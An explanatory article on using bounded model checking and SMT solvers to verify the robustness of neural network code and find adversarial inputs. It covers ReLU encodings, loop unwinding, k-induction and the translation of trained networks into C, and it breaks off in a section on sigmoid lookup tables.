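# Bounded model checking of neural networks to find adversarial inputs

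## Adversarial inputs, logic solvers and model checking

Bounded model checking is a method for finding errors in hardware and software. A tool translates a program, and a property that should hold whenever the program runs, into a single logical formula. Some assignment of values makes the formula true exactly when a run of limited length violates the property, so a general-purpose solver can look for bugs by searching for such an assignment. Engineers have applied the method to circuits since the late 1990s and to C programs since the early 2000s.

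A trained neural network is also a program, one that repeats multiplications, additions and the same simple function. The bug of most interest is the adversarial input, an input close to a correctly classified one that the network classifies differently. Most work on verifying networks starts from a mathematical description of the network, but bounded model checking can work on the code itself. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) argue in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* that mathematical descriptions miss errors that arise only in the implementation, for instance from rounding or from the libraries that run the network on a graphics processor.

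### What a network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of small units, called neurons, in one direction from input to output. For an image, the inputs are pixel brightnesses, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

The result u is the neuron's activation potential. The neuron then applies an activation function to u and sends the outcome to the next layer. Two common choices are

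ReLU(u) = max(0, u)  and  sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The sigmoid maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Without a nonlinear function like these, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training fixes the weights and biases, which are then constants in the program.

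Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons without biases, and an output that adds the two neurons together:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

For the input (0.749, 0.498), the activation potentials are 0.004 and 2.741, both positive, so the output is 2.745. If x₂ rises only from 0.498 to 0.500, the potential 2x₁ − 3x₂ drops to −0.002. That neuron then outputs 0, and the network follows a different formula. Any method that reasons about all inputs in a region has to account for such changes of formula.

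A classification network has one output neuron per class and assigns the input to the class with the highest output. If the outputs for the letters A, E and O are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.64, the network classifies the input as A. To change this classification, a disturbance only has to close the gap of 0.07 between the outputs for A and O.

### Adversarial inputs and local robustness

Such disturbances are easy to find. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for test images in which a change too small to see alters the network's prediction. Other networks often misclassified the same images, including networks with different layers or training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces earlier instances of the phenomenon to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004.

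Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the linear part of the network. A calculation with the neuron equation makes this explanation plausible. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs whose weights all have size 0.1. Shifting every input by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the activation potential by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, although no single pixel has changed noticeably.

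In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, with random weights. They prove that an input x with d numbers typically has an adversarial input at a distance of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. For d = 10,000, that is about a hundredth of ‖x‖, up to a constant factor, and it is essentially the closest possible. One step of gradient descent, the method used in training, is enough to find it. The proof does not cover trained networks or plain ReLU, so it is of little use for judging how vulnerable a particular network is. But it suggests that adversarial inputs are not just a result of careless training.

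The property that an adversarial input violates is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a proximity limit γ, if

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ γ:  class(x′) = class(x).

"Local" means that the claim covers only inputs near one input x, so a network can be robust around one picture of a stop sign and fragile around another.

The definition needs a way to measure distance, and the choice affects which altered images lie inside the region. Suppose an image of two pixels, (0.5, 0.5), is altered to (0.8, 0.9), so the pixels change by 0.3 and 0.4. The Euclidean norm of the change is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The maximum norm is the largest change, 0.4. With γ = 0.45, the altered image is therefore inside the region for the maximum norm but outside it for the Euclidean norm. Plotted with one axis per pixel, the Euclidean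 region is a disc around the original and the maximum-norm region is a square.

The gap between the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm widens with the number of pixels. If all 25 pixels of a small image change by 0.1, the maximum norm is still 0.1, while the Euclidean norm is 0.5. A value of γ is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified. The maximum norm is also easier for solvers to handle, because bounding it only sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, xᵢ − γ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + γ, whereas the Euclidean norm involves squaring unknowns. Sena and colleagues give this as one reason why developers of verification tools favor the maximum norm.

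Neither norm accounts for what an image shows, so a poorly chosen γ can make the robustness test meaningless. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa et al., 2019) uses 5×5-pixel images of vowels and reports a Euclidean distance of 2.449 between its "A" and its "O". A limit of 2.5 around the "A" would therefore include the "O", and a network that correctly put them in different classes would fail the test.

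### Why testing cannot settle the question

The obvious way to check robustness is to test many altered versions of an input. Finding one adversarial input proves that the network is not robust around the original, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust unless every allowed input has been tested. If each pixel of a 5×5 image may change by up to 10 grey levels in either direction, there are 21²⁵ possible images, or about 10³³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 36 quadrillion years.

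Attacks work much better than trying inputs at random. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and returns it to the permitted region whenever it leaves. Attacks sometimes come close to the best possible result. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used an exact method to find the smallest distances from the original inputs to adversarial ones on a small network for handwritten digits, and the distances found by another well-known attack were within 12% of that optimum.

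PGD can miss adversarial inputs near the edge of the region. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used exact search to find the distance to the nearest adversarial input, then ran PGD from a single random starting point. PGD did very well when the nearest adversarial input was close, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the limit. This suggests that a network could be made to look robust when it isn't by training it so that its adversarial inputs are just inside the limit.

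*SoundnessBench* (2024) deliberately built networks of roughly this kind by planting counterexamples during training and keeping only those that a set of strong attacks failed to find. Of 26 networks, 22 had at least seven such hidden counterexamples, mostly very close to the boundary between classes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a version of the benchmark to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe. Real defences have failed in a similar way unintentionally. NIST notes a history of published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

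Ordinary software has the same problem. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, give the example of a C function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer by returning −x when x is negative. It works for every input except −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart is one more than the largest value the type can hold. A million random tests would miss that input more than 99.9% of the time. Their tool, CBMC, finds it, and its solver needs only about 4 milliseconds, too little time to try all four billion possible inputs.

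### Satisfiability, and what SMT adds

What the solver does is decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, that is, whether some assignment of values makes it true. In the simplest case, SAT, the variables are only ever true or false. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", here is a formula with three clauses:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b)

Two variables allow four assignments, and each clause rules out one of them. For example, a ∨ b rules out the assignment where both are false. The three clauses leave only a = true, b = true, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, ¬a ∨ ¬b, rules out this last assignment and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

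A SAT solver can show that the four clauses are unsatisfiable without listing all the assignments. It might first guess that a is true. Then ¬a ∨ b requires b to be true and ¬a ∨ ¬b requires b to be false, so a must be false. But then a ∨ b requires b to be true and a ∨ ¬b requires it to be false, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. In a formula with thousands of variables, one such contradiction can eliminate an enormous number of assignments at once, and modern solvers turn each contradiction into an extra clause to avoid repeating it. An "unsatisfiable" result therefore covers every assignment, including those the solver never checked individually.

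Networks compute with numbers, and for that there is satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT formula may contain comparisons such as x + y < 10 wherever a SAT formula has a true/false variable. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe how most such solvers divide the work. Consider

(x < 2 ∨ x > 5) ∧ (x ≥ 2) ∧ (x + y < 10).

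A SAT solver treats each comparison as a true/false variable and might begin by making x < 2, x ≥ 2 and x + y < 10 true. A second component, which handles arithmetic, rejects this because x cannot be both below 2 and at least 2. The SAT solver adds a clause forbidding that combination and searches again. It must now make x > 5 true, and the arithmetic component finds values that fit, such as x = 6 and y = 0. Besides real numbers and integers, SMT solvers can handle arrays, floating-point numbers and bit-vectors, which are the fixed-length strings of bits that a processor works on.

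A ReLU neuron goes into this language directly. The equation y = ReLU(u) becomes

(u ≥ 0 ∧ y = u) ∨ (u < 0 ∧ y = 0).

To check local robustness, the verifier encodes its negation as a formula stating that some x′ within distance γ of x has a different class from x. Any satisfying assignment contains an adversarial input. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the region contains no adversarial input, at least for the network and arithmetic as encoded in the formula.

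Verification can be slow because each ReLU neuron splits the problem into two cases, on and off, so 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Many of these cannot occur within a small region, and a good solver can rule out many at once, but it is not guaranteed to rule out enough. NIST counts formal verification among the most promising answers to adversarial inputs and lists the computation it requires as the limitation. Sigmoid neurons are difficult for a different reason, which is that they contain an exponential function. iSAT3, the solver that Scheibler and colleagues used, accepts such functions, but it sometimes stops with only a small box of values that may or may not contain a solution.

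### Model checking

SAT and SMT solvers operate on logical formulas rather than programs. Model checking provides the link by treating a system as a set of states, some of them initial, and a transition relation that specifies which state can follow which. The task is to decide whether every sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions has some desired property. A sequence that lacks the property is a counterexample.

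*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, illustrates this with a three-bit register. At each step the bits shift by one place and a 0 should enter at the end, so after three steps the register should be all zeros, whatever its initial state. The example contains a deliberate mistake, with a 1 entering instead of the 0. The property to check is that the register will eventually be all zeros, starting from any of its eight states. A register that starts as 111 is a counterexample because it stays at 111 forever.

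A program's state consists of the values of all its variables and the current place in the code, and executing a statement is a transition. For the robustness question, the initial states are all the inputs within γ of the original, the transitions compute one neuron after another, and the property is that the final class is correct.

Each additional bit doubles the number of states, so listing them one by one is practical only for small systems. By the 1990s, model checkers represented whole sets of states at once with a data structure called a binary decision diagram (BDD). This let them handle systems with hundreds of state variables, but the diagrams could become too large for the computer's memory. Bounded model checking instead uses a solver to look for a counterexample of at most k steps. In general, this misses longer counterexamples, but a feedforward network finishes after a fixed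 number of steps, so a large enough k covers its entire computation.

Biere and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in 1999 for systems such as circuits. Clarke, Kroening and Yorav brought it to C in *Behavioral Consistency of C and Verilog Programs Using Bounded Model Checking* (2003), which checked whether a C program and a circuit design behave alike. A year later, Clarke, Kroening and Lerda's *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs* presented CBMC as needing only one input from the user, the bound. Neural networks were much harder to check. According to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), Pulina and Tacchella's SMT-based method of 2010 handled networks of 6 nodes. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and found 26 nodes already a challenge. They had translated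 the network and the physics of the cart into the solver's language. In 2019, Sena and colleagues applied the technique to network code, with what they call the first symbolic verification framework for networks in CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's graphics processors.

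## Building the formula for a bound k and reading its answer

The formula that a bounded model checker passes to its solver combines three smaller ones. I(s) is true when s is an initial state, T(s, s′) is true when s′ can follow s in one step, and φ(s) is true when the property holds in s. In their 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues combine them for a bound k as

B(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ)).

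The unknowns s₁ to sₖ are complete states, each with its own copy of every variable in the program. I(s₁) restricts the first state to the permitted starting points, which for the robustness question are the images within γ of the original. Each T requires one state to follow from the state before it. The assignments that satisfy I and every T are exactly the runs through k states. The final bracket requires at least one ¬φ(sᵢ) to be true, which removes the runs in which the property holds throughout.

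*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) works through an example with four states. Two processes share a resource, and each has one bit that is 1 while it uses the resource. The system starts in state 00, can move from there to 01 or 10, and then has to return to 00. The property is that the system never reaches 11, where both processes use the resource at once. In the example, a design error also allows a step from 10 to 11. B(1) is unsatisfiable because the only initial state is 00, and B(2) is unsatisfiable because the second state can only be 01 or 10. B(3) has the satisfying assignment 00, 10, 11, which is the counterexample.

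State numbering differs between papers. The original 1999 paper by Biere and colleagues starts at s₀, and so does *ESBMC v7.6* (2024), which describes a version of ESBMC, the model checker that Sena and colleagues use. With that numbering, a bound of k allows k steps and so k + 1 states, and the counterexample 00, 10, 11 appears at k = 2 rather than k = 3.

### Why the formula gives the right answer

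B(k) is unsatisfiable exactly when no counterexample of k or fewer states exists. The proof has two directions.

If B(k) has a satisfying assignment, its values for s₁ to sₖ start in an initial state and follow the transitions, so they describe a real run. The final bracket guarantees that φ fails in some state sᵢ of that run. The states s₁ to sᵢ therefore form a counterexample of at most k states.

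Conversely, suppose a counterexample has j states, with j ≤ k. If j < k, we can extend the run with further transitions until it has k states. The resulting run satisfies I and every T, and the bracket is true because φ fails in state j. So B(k) is satisfiable.

The run can only be extended if every state has a successor, which Biere and colleagues require of every system they consider. A program that has finished can meet this requirement by staying in its last state forever. Without this requirement, the formula could miss errors. If a program broke the property in its second state and then stopped, it would have no run of five states, so B(5) would be unsatisfiable even though B(2) is satisfiable.

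The 1999 formula also covers counterexamples that never end, such as the shift register stuck at 111. For these it adds the condition that the last state leads back to an earlier one, which lets a finite list of states represent an infinite run. Robustness doesn't need this condition because a wrong class shows up once the network has computed its output, after a finite run.

Raising k by one adds one more copy of T, so the formula grows in proportion to k, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. In the 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues describe checking a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, where output bit i requires a bound of i + 1. The solver needed less than a second for bit 0 but 226 seconds for bit 14. For bit 8, it used 29 seconds and 3 megabytes of memory, while the older method based on binary decision diagrams used more than a gigabyte.

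### From code to equations

Counting individual steps is inconvenient for software. Kroening and colleagues describe limiting loops and recursive calls as more practical, so the bound in CBMC is normally a number of loop passes. CBMC then turns the remaining code into equations.

Assignments are the first obstacle. The absolute-value function from the previous section sets y = x and then, if x is negative, sets y = −x. As equations, y = x and y = −x would have to hold simultaneously, which in ordinary arithmetic leaves only x = 0. Model checkers avoid this with static single assignment (SSA), a form of the program in which every assignment creates a new variable:

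y₁ = x
y₂ = −x
y₃ = (x < 0 ? y₂ : y₁)

The last line is an if-then-else term. It equals y₂ when x < 0 and y₁ otherwise, so it merges the program's two branches into one value. Checks inside a branch include that branch's condition. CBMC's overflow check applies only where the program computes −x, so the solver looks for an x that is negative and equal to −2,147,483,648. CBMC translates this small problem into 221 true/false variables and 203 clauses.

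Merging branches keeps the formula small. Each ReLU neuron can double the number of paths through the code, but it adds only one if-then-else term to the formula.

SSA equations serve the same purpose as the chain of T's in B(k), but with less copying, because a statement that changes one variable creates a new name only for that variable. In their 2021 paper, Sena and colleagues explain how the parts of B(k) correspond to network code. The initial states are those that satisfy the program's "assume" statements, each instruction defines a transition, and φ comes from the "assert" statements. In loop-free code with a single assertion, the final bracket of B(k) reduces to the negation of that assertion.

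### A network small enough to check by hand

The same 2021 paper contains a miniature network whose two inputs, x and y, can each be only 0 or 1. It has three ReLU neurons:

a = ReLU(2x − 3y),  b = ReLU(x + 4y),  f = ReLU(3x + y).

The program ends by asserting that a ≤ 2, b ≤ 5 and f ≤ 4. In SSA form, with the assertion negated, the formula is the conjunction of these lines:

x₁ and y₁ are each 0 or 1
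a₁ = 2x₁ − 3y₁
a₂ = (a₁ < 0 ? 0 : a₁)
b₁ = x₁ + 4y₁
b₂ = (b₁ < 0 ? 0 : b₁)
f₁ = 3x₁ + y₁
f₂ = (f₁ < 0 ? 0 : f₁)
a₂ > 2 ∨ b₂ > 5 ∨ f₂ > 4

There are only four inputs, so a table can confirm the solver's answer.

| x | y | 2x − 3y | a | b | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

No row violates the assertion, and the formula is unsatisfiable. A solver can establish this without the table. If a₂ were greater than 2, it would be positive, so the if-then-else term would have to take its second branch and a₁ would equal a₂. That requires 2x₁ − 3y₁ > 2. But 2x₁ is at most 2 and −3y₁ is at most 0, so this is impossible. Similar arguments exclude b₂ > 5 and f₂ > 4. (ESBMC would simplify the formula first, since b₁ and f₁ can never be negative, but the answer is the same.)

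If we tighten the first part of the assertion to a ≤ 1, the last line of the formula begins with a₂ > 1, and the same reasoning leads to 2x₁ − 3y₁ > 1. This time there is exactly one solution, x₁ = 1 and y₁ = 0, which gives a₂ = 2.

The satisfying assignment gives values for the input, a₁, a₂ and all the other variables, so the tool can print the run step by step. For an image classifier, the input part is the adversarial image, and the rest shows the activation potentials that led to the wrong class.

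### What a bound that is too low misses

The code for the miniature network has no loops, but code for larger networks usually computes the activation potential in a loop that adds one product at a time. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and the same Boolean inputs. Its loop starts with sum = 0 and i = 0. While i < 2, it adds the next product to the sum and increases i by one. After the loop, the program asserts sum ≥ −2. The assertion fails for x = 0, y = 1, where the sum is −3.

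Unwinding replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each behind the test i < 2. With k = 2, the equations are

sum₁ = 0,  sum₂ = sum₁ + 2x,  sum₃ = sum₂ − 3y,

and the solver finds the violation. With k = 1 there is no equation for the second product, and the outcome depends on what the checker does with a run that still has a pass to go.

If the checker let the program continue, the sum would be 2x, which is never below 0, so the solver would miss the real violation. It could also raise false alarms. For example, the true sum is always negative when y = 1, but the truncated sum is 0 or 2, so an assertion that the sum is negative in that case would appear to fail.

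An unwinding assertion avoids both problems. It is an extra check, placed after the last copy of the loop body, that the loop has finished. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) describes it as the negated loop bound. Here it checks that i < 2 is false. After one pass, i is 1, so the check fails and the user learns that the bound is too low. After two passes, i is 2 and the check succeeds.

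The alternative is an unwinding assumption, which puts the same condition in an "assume" statement. The checker then silently discards every run that needs more than k passes. With k = 1, it discards all four inputs before they reach the assertion, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever the assertion is, even sum = 1,000.

Early stopping is therefore one way an unsatisfiable result can be meaningless, but there are others. Kroening and colleagues warn that contradictory assumptions also make a check pass vacuously. When they ran CBMC on the absolute-value function without turning on the overflow check, it reported "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" even though it had generated no conditions to verify. A simple safeguard is to replace the final assertion temporarily with one that is always false. If the formula is still unsatisfiable, no run reaches the assertion.

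CBMC can include unwinding assertions on request. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate them on a binary search through 16 entries, where the assertion holds with a bound of 6 and fails with any lower bound. The search takes at most five iterations, since the range shrinks from 16 entries to 8, 4, 2, 1 and then none. CBMC needs a sixth copy of the loop for the test that ends it, so the bound can be one higher than the number of iterations.

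Errors inside a loop can appear long before the loop is fully unwound. Another program in the same chapter repeatedly takes and releases a lock, and the checker may choose any number of passes. The program lowers a counter at the end of every pass, even if it never took the lock, so on the next pass the counter is not zero and the program tries to release a lock it doesn't hold. CBMC finds no errors with a bound of 1 but finds this one with a bound of 2, although the loop could run about four billion times. An unwinding assumption would not hide the error, because assumptions affect only the assertions that come after them.

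All of this relies on the unwound loop behaving like the original. *Loop unrolling* (2025) notes that work on bounded model checking often assumes this without proof, and it gives a formal one.

### When "unsatisfiable" is a proof

*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to another verifier for C, lists the possible verdicts. If the formula is satisfiable, the verdict is FALSE and the satisfying assignment contains the error. If it is unsatisfiable, the verdict is TRUE only when all loops are finite and the bound unrolls them completely. Otherwise, the verdict is UNKNOWN, since an error may occur at a higher bound.

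The completeness threshold is the smallest bound at which an unsatisfiable formula proves the property. Every system with finitely many states has one for a given property. For properties that must hold in every state, checking as many steps as it takes to reach the most distant reachable state is enough. In the two-process example without the design error, the system can reach 01 and 10 from 00 in one step, and it can't reach any other state. Checking runs of one step therefore proves that the processes never use the resource together.

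For large systems, this distance is hard to calculate. A system with n true/false variables has at most 2ⁿ states, so the distance is less than 2ⁿ, but for realistic n that limit is far too high to be useful. Biere and colleagues suggest using the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, which a SAT solver can find. This length is never less than the distance, because the shortest route to a state never repeats one, but it can be much greater. If any of 1,000 states can follow any other, every state is one step away, while the longest run without repetition has 999 steps.

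Feedforward networks largely avoid this difficulty. Their loops run over the inputs and neurons of each layer, so the number of passes depends on the architecture and not on the input values. The vowel classifier of Sena and colleagues has 25 inputs and layers of 10, 4 and 5 neurons. The whole network performs 250 + 40 + 20 = 310 multiplications by weights, but the bound applies to each loop separately. The longest sum has 25 terms, one for each input, so 25 passes cover every sum, or 26 in a tool that counts the final test of the loop condition. If the unwinding assertions hold and the formula is unsatisfiable, no permitted input violates the property in the program as encoded.

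Long loops can be impractical to unwind even when their lengths are known. *Proving Safety with Trace Automata and Bounded Model Checking* (2014) gives an example with a million passes, in which the unwinding assertion fails for every smaller bound. The paper proposes adding a shortcut that performs many passes in one step, then excluding the runs that the shortcut makes redundant. In the example, one pass through the modified loop is enough for a proof.

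### Incremental bounded model checking

A user who doesn't know the right bound can start low and let the tool raise it. Sena and colleagues apply this incremental form of bounded model checking to neural network code in their 2019 and 2020 papers. Each round has two steps.

The tool first checks the base case, B(k), with unwinding assumptions in place of unwinding assertions. This ensures that any violation it reports is a violation of the property and not merely a sign that the bound is too low. If it finds none, it checks whether any run is still unfinished. Sena and colleagues write this second check, the forward condition, as

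F(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬ψ(sₖ),

where ψ(s) is true when no loop has further passes to make. F(k) leaves out the property, which the base case has already covered. If F(k) is unsatisfiable, every run has ended and the program is safe. If it is satisfiable, the tool increases k and begins the next round.

In the example with weights 2 and −3, the first round finds no violation because the unwinding assumption discards all runs. This result would be dangerous on its own, but the forward condition shows that the loop is unfinished. The second round unwinds the loop completely and finds a violation at x = 0, y = 1. If the assertion had been sum ≥ −3, the second round would have proved it.

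Raising the bound by one each time finds a shortest counterexample, measured in loop passes. ESBMC also allows larger increments, but these may produce a longer counterexample than necessary, and Sena and colleagues warn that they may even increase verification time. The procedure stops when it reaches a verdict or runs out of time or memory.

Rebuilding the formula in every round is wasteful. If the shortest counterexample has 100 states, building B(1) to B(100) separately takes 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 copies of T, whereas adding one copy per round takes only 99. Many solvers can keep the earlier formula and the clauses learned from it, and add only the new part. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, a survey co-written by the tool's lead developer, report that this made programs with deep loops more than three times faster to check, but that memory use can become prohibitive beyond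 a depth of about 500.

### Proving a property of a loop that never ends

Some programs never finish, so their forward condition is satisfiable for every k. This is the normal situation for control loops, including those that contain a neural network. To prove a property of such a program, ESBMC adds a third check to each round, the inductive step. With the states renumbered from 1, it is

S(k) = φ(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₖ) ∧ T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬φ(sₖ₊₁).

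A satisfying assignment consists of k states in which the property holds, followed by one in which it fails. The formula omits I(s₁), so the sequence may begin in any state, even one the program can never reach. The base case and inductive step together are called k-induction.

If B(k) and S(k) are both unsatisfiable, no run of any length violates the property. Suppose some run did, and consider its first bad state. Because B(k) is unsatisfiable, at least k states come before the bad state, and the property holds in all of them. The last k of these, together with the bad state, would satisfy S(k), which contradicts the assumption that S(k) is unsatisfiable.

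The three checks lead to the following decisions.

| Check | If satisfiable | If unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Base case B(k) | The program is unsafe, and the assignment is a counterexample | No violation within the bound; continue with the other checks |
| Forward condition F(k) | Some run is unfinished | The program is safe because all runs have ended |
| Inductive step S(k) | No conclusion | The program is safe by induction |

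If neither the forward condition nor the inductive step gives a proof, the tool raises k.

A satisfiable inductive step is inconclusive because the sequence may start from an unreachable state. Consider a three-bit counter that starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 6. It takes only even values, so the property that it never equals 5 holds. But S(1) is satisfiable because 5 follows 3, even though the counter never reaches 3. S(2) has the solution 1, 3, 5, and S(3) has 7, 1, 3, 5. S(4) is unsatisfiable because the value before 7 is 5, which violates the property, so the proof succeeds at k = 4. With a 32-bit counter, it would need k = 2³¹, more than two billion.

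The usual remedy is an invariant, a fact that holds throughout every run and excludes the unreachable states. Adding "the counter is even" to the inductive step proves the property at k = 1. Finding a suitable invariant automatically is difficult. According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC computes a range of possible values for each variable, which let it prove up to 7% more programs correct. Ranges wouldn't help with the 32-bit counter, since odd and even numbers are spread over the same range. ESBMC can also use invariants suggested by a large language model. It verifies each one before using it, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but does not lead to a false proof.

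*ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) illustrates where k-induction succeeds and fails on industrial controllers, which read inputs and compute outputs in an endless loop. A small k is typically enough to prove that a calculation cannot overflow if the calculation depends only on the current inputs. If the property depends on a counter that carries over from one pass to the next, the inductive step may remain satisfiable, and the verdict is then "unknown".

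## Writing the network and the robustness question as a program

A bounded model checker reads source code, but training a network produces a file of weights. To check the network, someone has to turn that file into a program, supply code for every function the program calls, and add the robustness question.

### From trained weights to code

Sena and colleagues began with CUDA. TensorFlow, a common Python library for building neural networks, runs them on Nvidia's graphics processors through cuBLAS, which does matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, which supplies activation functions and other network operations. Nvidia distributes both libraries as compiled code, so a tool that checks source code has no source to analyze when a program calls them.

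In their 2019 and 2020 papers, Sena and colleagues fill this gap with operational models, which are simplified code that stands in for library functions during verification. They worked from Nvidia's documentation, noted what each function requires and guarantees, and wrote code that returns the same result. The models leave out anything irrelevant to the property being checked, such as printing to the screen.

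The 2019 method needs only the network's weights and biases, and the 2020 method reads them from a file in NNet, a plain-text format for fully connected networks. Both then rebuild the network layer by layer with calls to the operational models. The checker therefore does not read the program that a developer has deployed, and it cannot find an error inside cuBLAS or cuDNN, because the models replace those libraries. The two papers describe this as verifying actual implementations, which is only partly right.

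In their 2021 paper, Sena and colleagues switched to ordinary single-threaded C. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a tool that accepts Keras, ONNX, TensorFlow and NNet files. The tool converts the network to C, and the user adds the property. A separate program, Frama-C, then calculates a range for each neuron, and the tool substitutes its models of arithmetic and activation functions before calling ESBMC.

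Other converters were written for small devices but also suit verification. In *Keras2c*, Conlin, Erickson and colleagues describe one they built for the control system of a fusion experiment. It has a C function for each type of layer, writes the weights into the C file, and orders the calls so that each layer runs after the layers that feed it. It can also keep the weights of large networks in separate files, but that option doesn't help here, because a checker that cannot read the weights has to treat them as unknown.

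The equivalent for ONNX, an exchange format for trained networks, is onnx2c. According to its description on ecosyste.ms, the generated code allocates all its memory at compile time and needs only C's standard math library. emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026) announces a newer converter that also generates code with a fixed memory layout and control flow. Microcontrollers need this predictability, and so do bounded model checkers, which can then unwind the code's loops completely.

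An ONNX file does not fully determine the C code generated from it. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that the format does not necessarily prescribe the order of operations, which can slightly change a floating-point sum. They converted benchmark networks with onnx2c and reran known counterexamples on the C code. For 2 of 208 properties, none of the counterexamples still worked.

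Conversion can also introduce cruder errors. The last layer of an NNet network normally has no ReLU, but the NNet reader in an older version of *package caisar*, part of a verification platform, adds one after every layer. Output scores of −1 and −3 would then both become 0. A later version does not add a ReLU after the last layer.

A proof about generated C is most trustworthy when the device runs that same C. If the network runs in Python or on a graphics processor, the C program is a translation, and the proof applies to the deployed network only to the extent that the two compute the same outputs.

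### Testing whether a model matches the original

Conformance testing runs an operational model and the original function on the same inputs and compares the results. Sena and colleagues did this for their CUDA models. keras2c automatically generates a similar test, which feeds random inputs to the Keras network and the C version and reports the largest difference between their outputs.

Such a test is only as good as its inputs. In their 2019 paper, Sena and colleagues print pseudocode for their model of cublasSgemm, the cuBLAS function that multiplies matrices. Each entry of the result is a separate sum of products, so the running sum must return to 0 before each entry. The 2019 pseudocode sets it to 0 only once, at the very start. The 2020 version puts the reset in the right place (shown here with ordinary arithmetic instead of the paper's fixed-point operators):

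```
for each row x of A:
    for each column y of B:
        sum = 0
        for each z:
            sum = sum + A[x][z] * B[z][y]
        C[x][y] = sum
```

The first two neurons of the miniature network from the previous section, with potentials 2x − 3y and x + 4y, show the effect of the missing reset. For x = 1, y = 0, the potentials should be 2 and 1, but without the reset the first is added to the second, which becomes 2 + 1 = 3. For the four possible inputs (x, y) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the second potential should be 0, 4, 1 and 5, but the faulty version gives 0, 1, 3 and 4. A checker using the faulty version would "prove" that the second potential never exceeds 4, although it is 5 for x = y = 1.

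A conformance test with a single output neuron or an all-zero input would miss this mistake. The 2019 pseudocode also multiplies A[x][z] by B[y][x], which does not give a matrix product. These are probably only printing errors, since Sena and colleagues confirmed their adversarial inputs separately in MATLAB.

The 2020 pseudocode for cudnnActivationForward, which applies the activation function, has a less obvious problem. The real function writes α × new + β × old to the output array, where new is the activation result and old is what the array already holds. The pseudocode instead computes β × sigmoid(α × input). Programs usually pass α = 1 and β = 0 to overwrite the old contents, and with those values the pseudocode returns 0 for every neuron. With α = β = 1 and an output array of zeros, it gives the same result as the real function, so a test that used only those values would pass.

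The comparison that Sena and colleagues call exhaustive can't have covered every input for matrix multiplication, because even one product of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. Testing every input is realistic for an activation function, since a function of a single 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion inputs. Manino and colleagues checked properties of functions such as the exponential on all of them.

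### Lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh

C programs normally compute the sigmoid's exponential with the math.h library, which verifiers support unevenly. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a rescaled sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, has the same problem. Sena and colleagues avoid the exponential by storing precomputed values in a table.

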